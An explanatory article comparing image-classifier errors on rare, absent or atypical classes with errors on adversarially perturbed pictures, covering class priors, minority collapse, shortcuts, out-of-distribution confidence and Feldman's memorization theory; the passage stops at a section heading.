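# Classifier errors on rare categories and adversarial errors: how they differ and what more training data changes

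## What are rare categories and adversarial errors?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as "deer", "horse" or "sparrow". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values (weights). People use them to identify species, recognise faces and help diagnose disease from medical images. Two kinds of classifier mistake each have their own research literature. The first is errors on rare classes, which had few examples in the training data. The second is errors on adversarial examples, which are pictures that somebody has altered very slightly, after a deliberate search, so that the classifier gets them wrong.

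Two invented examples show the difference. A nature reserve trains a classifier on many thousands of photographs of deer and a couple of dozen of horses. A horse walks past the camera in good light, and the classifier labels it a deer. Another classifier, trained on thousands of bird photographs, correctly labels a sharp picture of a sparrow. Somebody then changes every pixel by an amount too small to see, and the classifier labels the new picture a frog.

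### How a classifier learns and answers

A network turns the pixels of a picture into one raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a further step, the softmax function, converts them into probabilities. If the logit of class $k$ is $z_k$ and there are $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

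The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to one. Suppose the classes are deer, horse and fox, and a picture produces logits of 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which gives deer 84%, horse 11% and fox 4%. The classifier answers "deer". If the animal was a horse, the classifier has given a fairly high probability to a wrong answer.

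Training makes such answers less wrong on pictures that people have already labeled. The usual measure of wrongness, the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the animal is a deer and 2.17 if it is a horse. The training program works out how a small increase in each weight would change the loss (these rates of change together form the gradient), then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. Each picture contributes one term to the total loss, so a class with five thousand pictures affects the final weights far more than a class with twenty.

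### Rare, absent and atypical

Photo collections usually have many more pictures of some classes than of others. In an article on trail-camera photographs of wild animals, the software company MathWorks lists 1,282,762 pictures of mule deer, nearly a third of the collection, but only 32,849 of horses and 3,427 of roadrunners. A bar chart of the classes, sorted from largest to smallest, has a few tall bars followed by a long stretch of low ones. Such data is therefore called long-tailed, with the common classes forming the "head" and the rare ones the "tail".

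The standard measure of the unevenness is the imbalance ratio, which *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2021) defines as $n_1/n_K$, the number of training examples in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. For iNaturalist 2018, a collection of 437,513 training photographs of 8,142 species, the ratio is 500. Long-tailed data differs from other uneven data in its large number of small classes. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) stresses that these classes together have a significant influence, even if each one counts for little.

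A class can be rare in two senses that are easy to confuse. It can be small compared with other classes, which biases the network towards the larger ones, and it can be small in absolute terms, which leaves the network little to learn from. The trail-camera collection has 32,849 pictures of horses, which is a large number by most standards and small only compared with the number of deer pictures. The horses in the invented reserve are rare in both senses, as classes in the tail of long-tailed data usually are.

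A class with no training examples is at the far end of the same scale as rare classes, but it poses a different problem. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World*, treat classes with many, few and zero examples as one continuous spectrum and test a classifier on all of it. The classifier should return the correct name for a picture of a rare class, but no name on its list is correct for a picture of an absent class. Softmax still divides all of the probability among the listed classes, so the best possible outcome is that none of them gets a high probability. Liu and colleagues therefore add a cut-off, initially a probability of 0.1, for deciding that a picture belongs to an unknown class. The two aims conflict, because a method that generalises enough to recognise a class from five examples can also accept an object that belongs to no class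 on the list.

*Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a study of camera-trap classifiers for British wildlife, shows how much a classifier's output depends on its list of categories. One older model in the study, DeepFaune v1.5.0, had "squirrel" on its list but no individual squirrel species, so it could only return "squirrel", however clear the photograph was. Two newer models had the species on their lists and could return those names.

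Then there is the odd member of a familiar class. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, take the example of a brown dove where most doves are white. "Dove" may be a common class with plenty of photographs, but brown doves form a small subpopulation within it, that is, a small group of similar examples. Tang and colleagues separate this from class rarity with a formula. They divide the content of a picture into $z_c$, the features that make a dove a dove, and $z_a$, everything that can vary from one dove picture to the next (colour, posture, lighting, background). The probability of class $k$ then has three factors:

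$$p(k \mid z_c, z_a) = \frac{p(z_c \mid k)}{p(z_c)} \cdot \frac{p(z_a \mid k, z_c)}{p(z_a \mid z_c)} \cdot p(k)$$

The last factor, $p(k)$, is the class prior, the probability of the class before considering the picture. A network learns it from each class's share of the training data, and it is low for the reserve's horses. The middle factor compares how often an attribute occurs within the class with how often it occurs in all pictures that share the same basic features. This factor is lower for brown feathers on a dove than for white ones, so the brown dove gets a lower probability.

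Collecting the same number of pictures for every class makes $p(k)$ equal across classes but leaves the middle factor unchanged. Tang and colleagues did this with a dataset in which people had labelled the attributes, and the attributes within each class stayed long-tailed. They think strictly balancing the attributes is impossible because there are innumerable possible combinations. The middle factor can also cause errors on a rare class. Photographs of tractors usually show a field, so a harvester (a rarer vehicle) in a field is at high risk of being labelled "tractor".

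The number of training examples is therefore only a rough guide to accuracy. *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets* (2025) notes that most researchers assume small classes are the weak ones, but cites two studies that found higher accuracy on some rare classes than on common ones. Presumably, accuracy on a rare class depends a good deal on whether a common class looks like it, as deer look like horses.

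### Adversarial examples and the search behind them

None of these kinds of unfamiliarity applies to the sparrow. Its class was common, the photograph was typical, and the classifier had labelled it correctly before it was altered. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named such altered pictures "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

The usual definition starts from a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a size limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), the most by which any pixel value may change. An attacker looks for the change $\eta$ within that limit that raises the loss most:

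$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta,\, x+\eta,\, y)$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Training and attacks both use the gradient of the loss. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed pictures, while an attack changes the pixels to raise the loss with the weights fixed.

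Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. Their method computes, for each pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is an approximation because it treats the loss as a straight slope around the picture, but it was enough to cause errors in many kinds of model. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 changed the answer that GoogLeNet, a then-current classifier, gave for a photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection used in much of this research. An ordinary image file stores each colour value in 256 steps, and 0.007 corresponded to the smallest of those steps. Nobody can see a change of that size because it is close to what the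 file format rounds away.

Szegedy and colleagues had worked the other way round, choosing a wrong label in advance and looking for the smallest change that would produce it. An attacker can therefore choose which mistake the classifier makes. In one of their illustrations, a column of altered photographs shows quite different things, all classified as "ostrich". The team measured the size of the change over all the pixels together rather than at the most altered one. Both measures are stand-ins for what matters, which is that a person would see no difference. The idea has hardly changed in more than a decade. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes two inputs that look identical to the human eye and get different answers.

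Search is much of what defines an adversarial error, because a change computed to fool a network can cause errors at a much smaller size than random noise. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on small networks that read handwritten digits, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For one network with two hidden layers, random noise with a typical size of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the digits. Searched changes with an average size of 0.058 caused errors on every digit. Researchers have offered several explanations for why such changes exist even where training data is plentiful.

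A natural error needs no computation of this kind. The horse walks past the camera, and the classifier mislabels it. Researchers do sometimes search for natural errors, though. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a well-known test set of unaltered photographs showing objects from classes that ImageNet classifiers are trained to recognize. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), the collectors ran photographs that users had uploaded and tagged through a standard network. They discarded those that the network labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence, removed pictures with several objects by hand, and kept 7,500. Despite the title, these are natural errors, because the collectors selected existing photographs without changing them. A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains objects from classes absent from the usual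 ImageNet training list, so a classifier should respond to them with low confidence.

### What average accuracy hides

The most common measure of a classifier is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures, of which 990 show common classes and 10 show a rare one. A classifier that gets 95% of the common pictures right and 20% of the rare ones scores 94.25% overall. A second classifier that does equally well on the common pictures but never gives the rare label scores 94.05%. A reader couldn't tell from these totals alone that the second classifier is useless for the rare class and the first is nearly so.

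One fix is to compute the accuracy of each class and then average over classes, so that a class with ten pictures counts as much as a class with a thousand. If the 990 common pictures belong to nine classes, the average over the ten classes is 87.5%. This average shows poor accuracy on rare classes more clearly, but it is still one number, and researchers on long-tailed data usually also report accuracy separately for common, medium-frequency and rare classes.

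In 2019, Liu and colleagues built ImageNet-LT, a cut-down ImageNet that they deliberately made long-tailed, with 1,000 classes and between 5 and 1,280 training pictures in each. Their test set had equal numbers from every class. A small standard network with no special treatment for rare classes labelled 20.9% of the test pictures correctly, but this overall figure doesn't show how much accuracy differed between common and rare classes. The network reached 40.9% on classes with more than 100 training pictures, 10.7% on classes with 20 to 100, and 0.4% on classes with fewer than 20. Blind guessing would give 0.1%. The network was weak by present standards, and the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in the same work raised accuracy on the rarest group to 18.5%.

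In the recent study *Standing on Open Shoulders*, the British test pictures included hundreds of roe deer but only three of red squirrels, all from one sequence. Both of the newer models labelled all three as grey squirrels. Three pictures barely affect an average and are far too few to estimate an error rate. But the study rates mistaking red squirrels for grey ones as the most consequential direction of error for selective traps, an intended use that depends on telling species apart.

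Average accuracy also hides adversarial errors, but for a different reason. An ordinary test set contains no pictures altered to fool the classifier, so even a breakdown of the results by class cannot reveal these errors. The digit network that misclassified every picture altered by the search had an error rate of only 1.64% on ordinary test digits. To measure the weakness, a tester has to run the attack and calculate the robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest allowed change the attack finds. Robust accuracy depends on the limit on the size of the change and on the quality of the search, since a weak attack makes a classifier look safer than it is.

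The obvious way for the reserve to address its horse problem is to photograph more horses. How much would that help? And would any number of extra photographs, of horses or sparrows, have stopped the classifier from labeling the altered sparrow a frog?

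## What does a network do with an object it has seldom or never seen?

The reserve's classifier labels a clear picture of a horse "deer" largely because deer pictures outnumber horse pictures in its training data, which makes "deer" the default answer. With so few horse pictures, the network also learns little about what distinguishes a horse. In extreme cases, the trained network can't tell one rare class from another.

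### How "deer" becomes the default answer

With softmax and cross-entropy loss, each training picture raises the logit of its own class and lowers the others. The gradient for the logit of class $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if $k$ is the correct class and $p_k$ if it is not, where $p_k$ is the probability the network gives to class $k$. Training moves the logit in the opposite direction from the gradient, and the change is larger the more wrong the network was.

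Suppose a network with only two classes is trained on 100 pictures of deer and one of a horse, and starts by giving each class a probability of 50% on every picture. Each deer picture pushes the horse logit down by 0.5 and the horse picture pushes it up by 0.5, for a net downward push of 49.5. The logit falls until the pushes balance. If the network cannot yet tell the animals apart, they balance when it gives "horse" a probability of 1/101, because the 100 deer pictures then push down by 1/101 each and the horse picture pushes up by 100/101. This probability equals the share of horses in the training data, so the network has learned the class prior without anybody supplying it.

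Later in training the network does pick up differences between the animals, and its probabilities come to depend on the picture. The prior remains as a head start for deer that the evidence in the picture has to overcome. Bayes' rule gives the size of the head start. Suppose that deer outnumber horses 100 to 1 in training, and that a camera takes a blurred picture of a kind that is 20 times likelier from a horse than from a deer. Then

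$$\frac{P(\text{deer} \mid \text{view})}{P(\text{horse} \mid \text{view})} = \frac{P(\text{view} \mid \text{deer})}{P(\text{view} \mid \text{horse})} \times \frac{P(\text{deer})}{P(\text{horse})} = \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{100}{1} = 5$$

The odds are 5 to 1 in favour of deer, a probability of 83%, even though the picture is strong evidence for a horse. With equal numbers of deer and horses, the same picture would give odds of 20 to 1 in favour of horse, or 95%.

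Mistaking a blurred horse for a deer can be a reasonable error when deer pictures are far more common. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures of deer and 100 of horses, and the same blurred view appears in 1% of the deer pictures and 20% of the horse pictures. That gives 100 blurred deer and 20 blurred horses. Answering "deer" for all 120 is right five times out of six, and no other rule based on this view alone does better.

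It can still be the wrong answer for the person using the classifier. The rule mislabels all 20 blurred horses, so it doesn't help someone who put up the cameras to find horses. If missing a horse is more than five times as bad for that person as a false alarm, "horse" is the better answer even at these odds. The proportions can also change, since a camera next to a stable may photograph as many horses as deer. Tests of long-tailed recognition usually include such a change. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, make the common assumption that each class looks the same in training and testing and that only the class proportions differ, with all classes equally frequent in the test.

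If that assumption holds, subtraction can correct the error. On the logit scale, the 100-to-1 prior favours deer by ln 100, about 4.6, and the blurred view favours horse by ln 20, about 3.0. Subtracting 4.6 from the deer logit puts the horse ahead, and some corrections for the class prior do this. But it works only if the network has correctly learned that a horse is 20 times as likely as a deer to produce this view, and a couple of dozen horse pictures may not be enough for that.

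### How rare classes can merge in the last layer

A network first turns the picture into a list of numbers called features. For each class, the last layer has a list of weights, one for each feature. To get the logit of class $k$, the layer multiplies each feature by its matching weight and adds up the results, written $w_k \cdot h$ for weights $w_k$ and features $h$. If we picture both lists as arrows, the logit is high when the arrows point the same way. Two classes with the same weights get the same logit for every picture.

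When every class has the same number of training pictures, long training tends to spread the weight arrows as far apart as they can go. With ten classes, that is about 96 degrees between any two. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, asked what happens when the numbers are unequal. They simplified the problem by dropping the pixels and all the layers except the last, and letting the features of each training picture take whatever values reduce the loss most:

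$$\min_{W,H}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,\,i}\mathcal{L}(W h_{k,i},\, y_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of training pictures, $W$ collects the weights of all the classes, $H$ collects the features of all the pictures, $h_{k,i}$ is the feature list of picture $i$ in class $k$, and $y_k$ is the label of that class. Two limits keep the arrows from growing without bound. The squared length of the weight arrows, averaged over the classes, can be at most $E_W$. The squared length of the feature arrows, averaged within each class and then over the classes, can be at most $E_H$. These limits stand in for weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

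Fang and colleagues then gave some classes $n_A$ pictures each and the rest a smaller number, $n_B$. As the ratio $R = n_A/n_B$ grows, the common classes make up a growing share of the total loss. The best solution uses the limited lengths and angles to separate the common classes, and the arrows of the rare classes move closer together. At a finite threshold $R_0$, the angles between the rare classes' arrows reach zero and their lengths become about equal. Above this threshold, the network gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the picture shows. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse.

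Collapse therefore occurs when $R \ge R_0$, where the threshold $R_0$ depends on the numbers of common and rare classes and on the two limits. Tighter limits lower the threshold. The evidence that the threshold is finite comes from solving the model numerically. The proof covers only the case where $R$ grows without bound, and Fang and colleagues left open whether exact equality holds at a finite ratio.

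The collapse results from the way the loss adds up, not from horses looking like deer or from poor photographs, because the features in this model can take any values. A network in this state can't correctly label even the rare examples it trained on. This barely raises the average loss because those examples are such a small part of the total.

To check whether results from such a simple model apply to real networks, Fang and colleagues trained two types of network on two ten-class collections, one of clothing and one of small photographs of animals and vehicles, after removing most of the pictures from some of the classes. The weights of the rare classes did collapse, and they did so at a lower ratio when weight decay was stronger. For one network trained with seven common classes, the collapse was complete at 3,000 to 1 on the clothing, which left two pictures in each rare class, and at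 5,000 to 1 on the photographs, which left one.

Fang and colleagues also tested the effect of being rare relative to other classes, separately from the effect of having few examples. They kept the rare classes at five or six pictures each and compared two training sets. The common classes were just as small in one set and a thousand times larger in the other. The networks did worse on the rare classes when trained on the larger set. On the clothing pictures, accuracy on the rare classes at the 1,000-to-1 ratio ranged from 5.5% to 34.3%, depending on the network and the number of common classes. Blind guessing among ten classes would give 10%. This suggests that collecting more deer pictures for the reserve's classifier, with no special treatment for horses, could make it worse at recognising horses.

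### Why a few pictures make the background a good clue

The last layer classifies an object using only the features it receives from earlier layers. Because all classes share these features, training shapes them mainly to tell common classes apart. *Long-Tailed Recognition via Information-Preservable Two-Stage Learning* (Lin and Yuan, 2025) attributes poor results on rare classes both to the poor features that training on skewed data produces and to decision boundaries that favour the common classes.

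Features can be poor because they measure the wrong thing. Suppose that 80% of all horse pictures in the reserve show a certain fence, which never appears behind a deer. If the training set has five horse pictures, chosen independently, the chance that all five show the fence, so that "fence means horse" fits every training example, is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With 500 horse pictures, the chance is practically zero. If the network learns this rule, it gives the training horses a high probability, so $p_k - 1$ is close to zero and further training does little to teach it the shape of a horse. Researchers call this kind of clue a shortcut, and it fails when a horse appears without the fence.

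Five real pictures of a rare thing are often less varied than five independent draws would be, because they may all come from one place or one afternoon. Wan and colleagues argue that this makes a network especially likely to rely on shortcuts for rare classes. In their example, the network recognizes a tench, a common class in their data, from the part of the picture that shows the fish, but it takes much of its evidence for a speedboat, a rare class, from the sea.

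To check whether this is a general pattern, Wan and colleagues used class activation maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contribute most to a class's score. They trained one network on a balanced collection of 100 classes and another on a long-tailed version of it. For the same pictures, the two networks' maps were very similar for common classes and much less similar for rare ones. Wan and colleagues use the balanced network's maps as the standard for whether a network relies on the object, which is plausible but indirect. A map can differ from the standard because the network relies on the background, or because it has learned the object badly and its evidence is scattered.

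Their attempted repair adds some support. They trained networks to make the maps for rare classes more like the maps the same network produced for common classes. Adding this to five existing methods on ImageNet-LT raised accuracy on the rarest classes by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points. Directing the maps to the centre of the picture instead made the results worse, so the gain didn't come from objects usually being in the middle. Shortcuts seem to be part of the problem, but gains of this size leave most of the gap between rare and common classes in place.

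### Horses in a real camera-trap collection

The invented horse has some real counterparts. In *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset*, Liu and Burghardt (2025) studied the North America Camera Trap Images, 3.7 million pictures covering 48 classes of animal. Domestic cows account for 2,109,009 of them. Liu and Burghardt kept at most 100,000 pictures of any class, which left 816,495. Six classes still had fewer than 20 pictures, so the largest class was more than 5,000 times the size of the smallest.

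Liu and Burghardt trained several versions of a standard network on 80% of these camera-trap pictures and tested them on a random 10%. The best version used a loss designed for long-tailed data and classified 99.40% of pictures correctly overall and 99.22% in the rare classes. These scores are weak evidence that scarcity barely affects accuracy, because a camera trap takes bursts of pictures, and a random split can put one frame of a passing animal in the training set and the next, nearly identical, frame in the test set. Liu and Burghardt point this out and call the test biased. Even on this easy test, horses and wild turkeys were among the classes with the lowest accuracy.

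For a harder test they took pictures from a different camera-trap collection, ENA-Detection, and kept the nine classes that it shared with the training data. All nine are rare classes in the training data. The best version's accuracy fell to 52.55%, with very large differences between species:

| Class | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 344 | 87.79% |
| American black bear | 475 | 77.05% |
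| Virginia opossum | 725 | 65.79% |
| Bobcat | 333 | 61.26% |
| Red fox | 413 | 54.72% |
| Eastern gray squirrel | 312 | 45.51% |
| Striped skunk | 297 | 21.55% |
| Wild turkey | 427 | 0.00% |
| Horse | 63 | 0.00% |

The network labelled 28 of the 63 horses "domestic cow", 19 "red deer", and most of the rest "coyote", "cougar" or "black bear". Cows and red deer are among the most common classes in the training data, so a learned class prior could explain those errors. Resemblance could too, since both are large hoofed animals. The turkey errors help a little more in distinguishing the two explanations. The network labelled 193 turkeys "unidentified bird", which is close, but it labelled 113 "wild boar", another very common class that doesn't look much like a turkey. The wild boar labels are easier to explain by the prior than by resemblance, although many of the turkey pictures were dark,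 blurred or partly blocked.

Scarcity may not be the only cause, because the test pictures also differed from the training pictures in other ways. Liu and Burghardt describe the horses in the training pictures as often blurry or partly hidden, while the test pictures included infrared shots at night, unusual poses and animals only partly in the frame. Because the horse class had both little training data and changed conditions, we cannot tell from its 0% alone which mattered more.

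*Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (Liu and Burghardt, 2026), an extended version of the study, added a test on pictures from Missouri that include two of the common classes, red deer and wild boar. With the special loss, the network got 65% to 72% of the red deer right, depending on the training schedule, and practically none of the wild boar (0.00% or 0.05%). So changed conditions can ruin accuracy on a class with plenty of training pictures, while the network still got 88% of coyotes, a rare class, right under a change of conditions. The horse result is therefore not a reliable measure of what scarcity does. A cleaner experiment would keep all the pictures from some camera sites for testing and change only the number of horses in the training set.

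Liu and Burghardt suggest that the special loss itself harmed the common classes in Missouri, because it favours rare classes at their expense. Their figures give this little support, since training with the special loss gave higher overall accuracy on the Missouri pictures than training with the ordinary loss and the same optimiser, both with the best training schedule (35.7% against 31.9%) and without it (39.0% against 33.5%).

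Liu and Burghardt also conclude that the training pictures did not contain enough information about what a horse looks like, and that the remedy probably has to come from the data. This seems better founded than their other conclusion. Horses and turkeys stayed at or near the bottom under every loss tested, including losses that give rare classes more influence. If the class prior were the whole problem, those losses should have corrected at least some of the errors on horses.

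### Objects that belong to no class on the list

Suppose a llama escapes from a farm and walks past the reserve's camera. The classifier had a label for horses, but it has none for llamas. Any answer it gives will be wrong, so it matters whether the error can be detected from its probabilities. Two findings on this seem to conflict.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) gave a mathematical reason to expect high confidence, and so no warning, on inputs far from the training data. Their result applies to networks built from ReLU units, a very common type that passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As all the values of an input are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the units eventually stop switching between zero and positive, and every logit then changes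 along a straight line. Unless two lines tie for the highest slope, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing, and the probability of its class approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 10 points gives a probability of 99.995%.

The theorem holds for almost every direction, but only for inputs scaled up without limit. Pixel values have a maximum, so no camera can produce such inputs. The theorem still shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance from the training data.

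Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied out-of-distribution inputs that a network might actually receive. They used eight datasets, seven of images and one of text. Some test images had added noise or blur, some were sketches or artworks of familiar objects, and some showed new subtypes of a known class. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more unfamiliar the inputs, the closer the network's predictions usually came to a constant guess.

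That constant is the best answer a program could give without looking at the input. For an ordinary classifier, it equals the class shares in the training data, which is where the pushes from 100 deer and one horse balanced. Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the size of the features. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with the weights in the later layers, so they shrink as they pass through the network. Each layer also adds constants, called biases, that do not depend on the input. When the features shrink, the biases determine most of the output. To check this, Kang and colleagues set the features near the end of small image networks to zero, and the output came close to the class shares.

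The two findings are compatible because they involve different kinds of distance. Multiplying an input by a huge number makes the features larger, while the realistic changes in most of Kang and colleagues' tests made them smaller. The exceptions they report fit this account. When they altered handwritten digits with the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the features became larger than those of the original digits and the predictions moved away from the constant guess. An adversarial example can therefore get a more confident prediction than an ordinary picture, whereas an unfamiliar object would tend to get a less confident one. Another exception, which involved no attack, was a network trained to estimate age from photographs of faces. It gave higher ages as the experimenters added more speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Kang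 and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

With ten equally common classes, a constant guess is cautious, giving each class 10%. In the reserve, it would give deer 99%. If the llama pushed the classifier all the way to its constant guess, the classifier would answer "deer" with near certainty, and no cut-off on confidence would catch the error. This is an untested inference from Kang and colleagues' account, but it suggests that long-tailed training data can make a classifier highly confident in a wrong answer when low confidence would otherwise have been a useful warning. The real horses did not push the classifier that far. None of the 63 was labelled "wild boar", even though wild boar is one of the most common classes, so the pictures must still have influenced the answers.

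A network's drift toward a constant guess on unfamiliar inputs can provide a warning if the network is trained for it. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward for each possible answer: 1 point for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, guessing any class without regard to the image scores $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ points on average, so a network that drifts to its constant guess will decline. In tests on four image datasets, these networks declined more often as the images became less familiar, and they scored considerably higher than ordinary classifiers, which almost never declined.

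That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the ordinary classifiers had no cut-off for low confidence. With these rewards, answering is worthwhile only if the probability of being right is above 80%, and a classifier with reliable probabilities could apply that rule. Kang and colleagues included such a version as an upper bound, but they adjusted its probabilities on the unfamiliar images themselves, which nobody can do in advance for an unfamiliar object such as a llama. They also say that existing methods probably do better than theirs, and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), who found that the highest softmax probability tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs and is a surprisingly effective warning sign on its own.

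In all four tests the correct class was still on the list, though its style, subtype or noise level was unfamiliar. The results are therefore of little use for estimating how often even a well-designed classifier would flag the llama. An animal that shares most of its features with a listed class is likely to be the hardest to flag.

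## Why can a single rare training example matter so much?

The classifier had no training pictures of llamas. It had a couple of dozen of horses, but perhaps only one shows a horse lying down. Whether the classifier learns the right label for that picture may determine how it labels every later picture of a horse lying down. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) develops a mathematical theory of cases like this.

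Feldman wanted to explain why networks typically get 95% to 100% of their training pictures right even when they get only 50% to 80% of new pictures right. The training pictures they get right include mislabelled ones and oddities whose labels nobody could predict from the other pictures. On the traditional view, a well-tuned training method should not fit such pictures, because fitting them makes the model more complex without helping it classify new ones. Feldman argues that on long-tailed data, a method that doesn't fit the useless oddities will also fail to fit useful ones, because it can't distinguish between them.

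### Useful and useless singletons

In the theory, each class is a mixture of subpopulations, such as buses seen from the side, from behind or half hidden by a tree. A few of these subpopulations are common and most are rare. The training program isn't given a list of them or told how common each one is.

A training set drawn from such a mixture contains many singletons, which are subpopulations represented by exactly one example. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures. One singleton might make up one in 1,000 of all pictures, so learning its label helps with 0.1% of future pictures. Another might make up one in a million and be in the training set by luck, so learning its label helps with almost none of them. Both have one training picture, so counting pictures cannot distinguish them.

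One of Feldman's example distributions shows the effect of this uncertainty. Half of all pictures come from 500 groups with a frequency of one in 1,000 each, and the other half come from 500,000 groups with a frequency of one in a million each. A training set of 1,000 pictures will contain, on average, about 184 singletons from the more common groups and about 500 from the very rare ones. The 184 groups together make up 18.4% of future pictures, while the 500 make up only 0.05%. If a training method had a list of the true frequencies, it could learn the 184 useful labels and ignore the other 500 with almost no loss of accuracy. Without the list, it has to learn all 684 to be sure of getting the 184.

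### What it costs to leave a singleton unlearned

Feldman's main result puts a lower limit on the error of any training method:

$$\text{error} \ \ge\ \text{optimum} + \tau_1 \times \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons not fitted}]$$

The error is the expected share of new pictures that the classifier gets wrong, and the optimum is the lowest such error that any method could reach from the same data. A singleton is "not fitted" if the trained classifier gets that training picture wrong. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over everything random, including which pictures end up in the training set. The cost per singleton, $\tau_1$ (tau one), is

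$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where $n$ is the number of training pictures and $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation. The chance that a group of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once among $n$ pictures is $n\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$. The formula weights each possible frequency by this chance and takes the average (the $n$ cancels). So $\tau_1$ is how common a group is on average, given that the training set contains one picture of it. It is also the share of future pictures that the classifier can expect to get wrong if it gives that group the wrong label. In the example with 684 singletons, $\tau_1$ is about 0.00027, or $0.27/n$.

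Feldman also works out the cost for a Zipf distribution, a standard model of long-tailed data in which the $i$-th most common group has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. He takes 50,000 groups and 50,000 training pictures. About 17% of the pictures are then singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, so leaving one of them unlearned costs about one extra error in every 106,000 new pictures. That is tiny, but there are some 8,500 singletons. Leaving all of them unlearned costs

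$$0.17\,n \times \frac{0.47}{n} \approx 0.08$$

or 8% of new pictures. Feldman gives a loss of about 7% for a problem with ten equally common classes. The difference probably comes from lucky guesses, since a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes still gets a tenth of the singletons right, and 90% of 8% is about 7%. His figure for two classes, 4%, fits the same explanation.

Even the best possible method gets about 15% of new pictures wrong in the ten-class example. This is because about 17% of new pictures come from groups with no training picture, and under the model's assumptions a classifier can only guess at those.

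The added error depends on some groups having frequencies near $1/n$. If every group is either far more common or far rarer than that, $\tau_1$ is negligible even when the training set is full of singletons, because nearly all the singletons come from groups too rare to affect overall error much. The result is also only a lower limit. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) points out that Feldman does not give conditions that guarantee learning succeeds.

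### What counts as memorizing a label

A classifier can get a singleton right without memorizing anything, if the other pictures are enough to predict its label. Feldman therefore defines label memorization by a comparison:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training method, $S$ is the training set, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the same set without picture $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. The network $h$ varies from one training run to the next because training is partly random. Suppose that networks trained with the picture of the horse lying down label it correctly 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time. The picture's memorization score is then 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. A typical picture of a white dove would score close to zero, because networks can learn to label it correctly from thousands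 of similar pictures.

The average memorization score over a training set nearly equals the gap between accuracy on training pictures and on new ones. A network that classifies 99% of its training pictures and 70% of new pictures correctly has an average score of about 0.29, so it must have memorized many labels.

Several common techniques limit memorization. One is shrinking a network to save computing power. Another is differential privacy, which protects the people in the training data by limiting how much any one example can affect the result. Feldman calculates that limiting memorization raises error more for small groups. In his example, two groups are equally varied, but one has 50,000 training pictures and the other 10,000. Capping the memorization score at 0.5 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. Experiments he cites on privacy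 and compressed networks found the same pattern. If the reserve's staff compressed their classifier to run inside the cameras, they should expect it to get worse at horses before it got worse at deer.

### Measuring the influence of one picture

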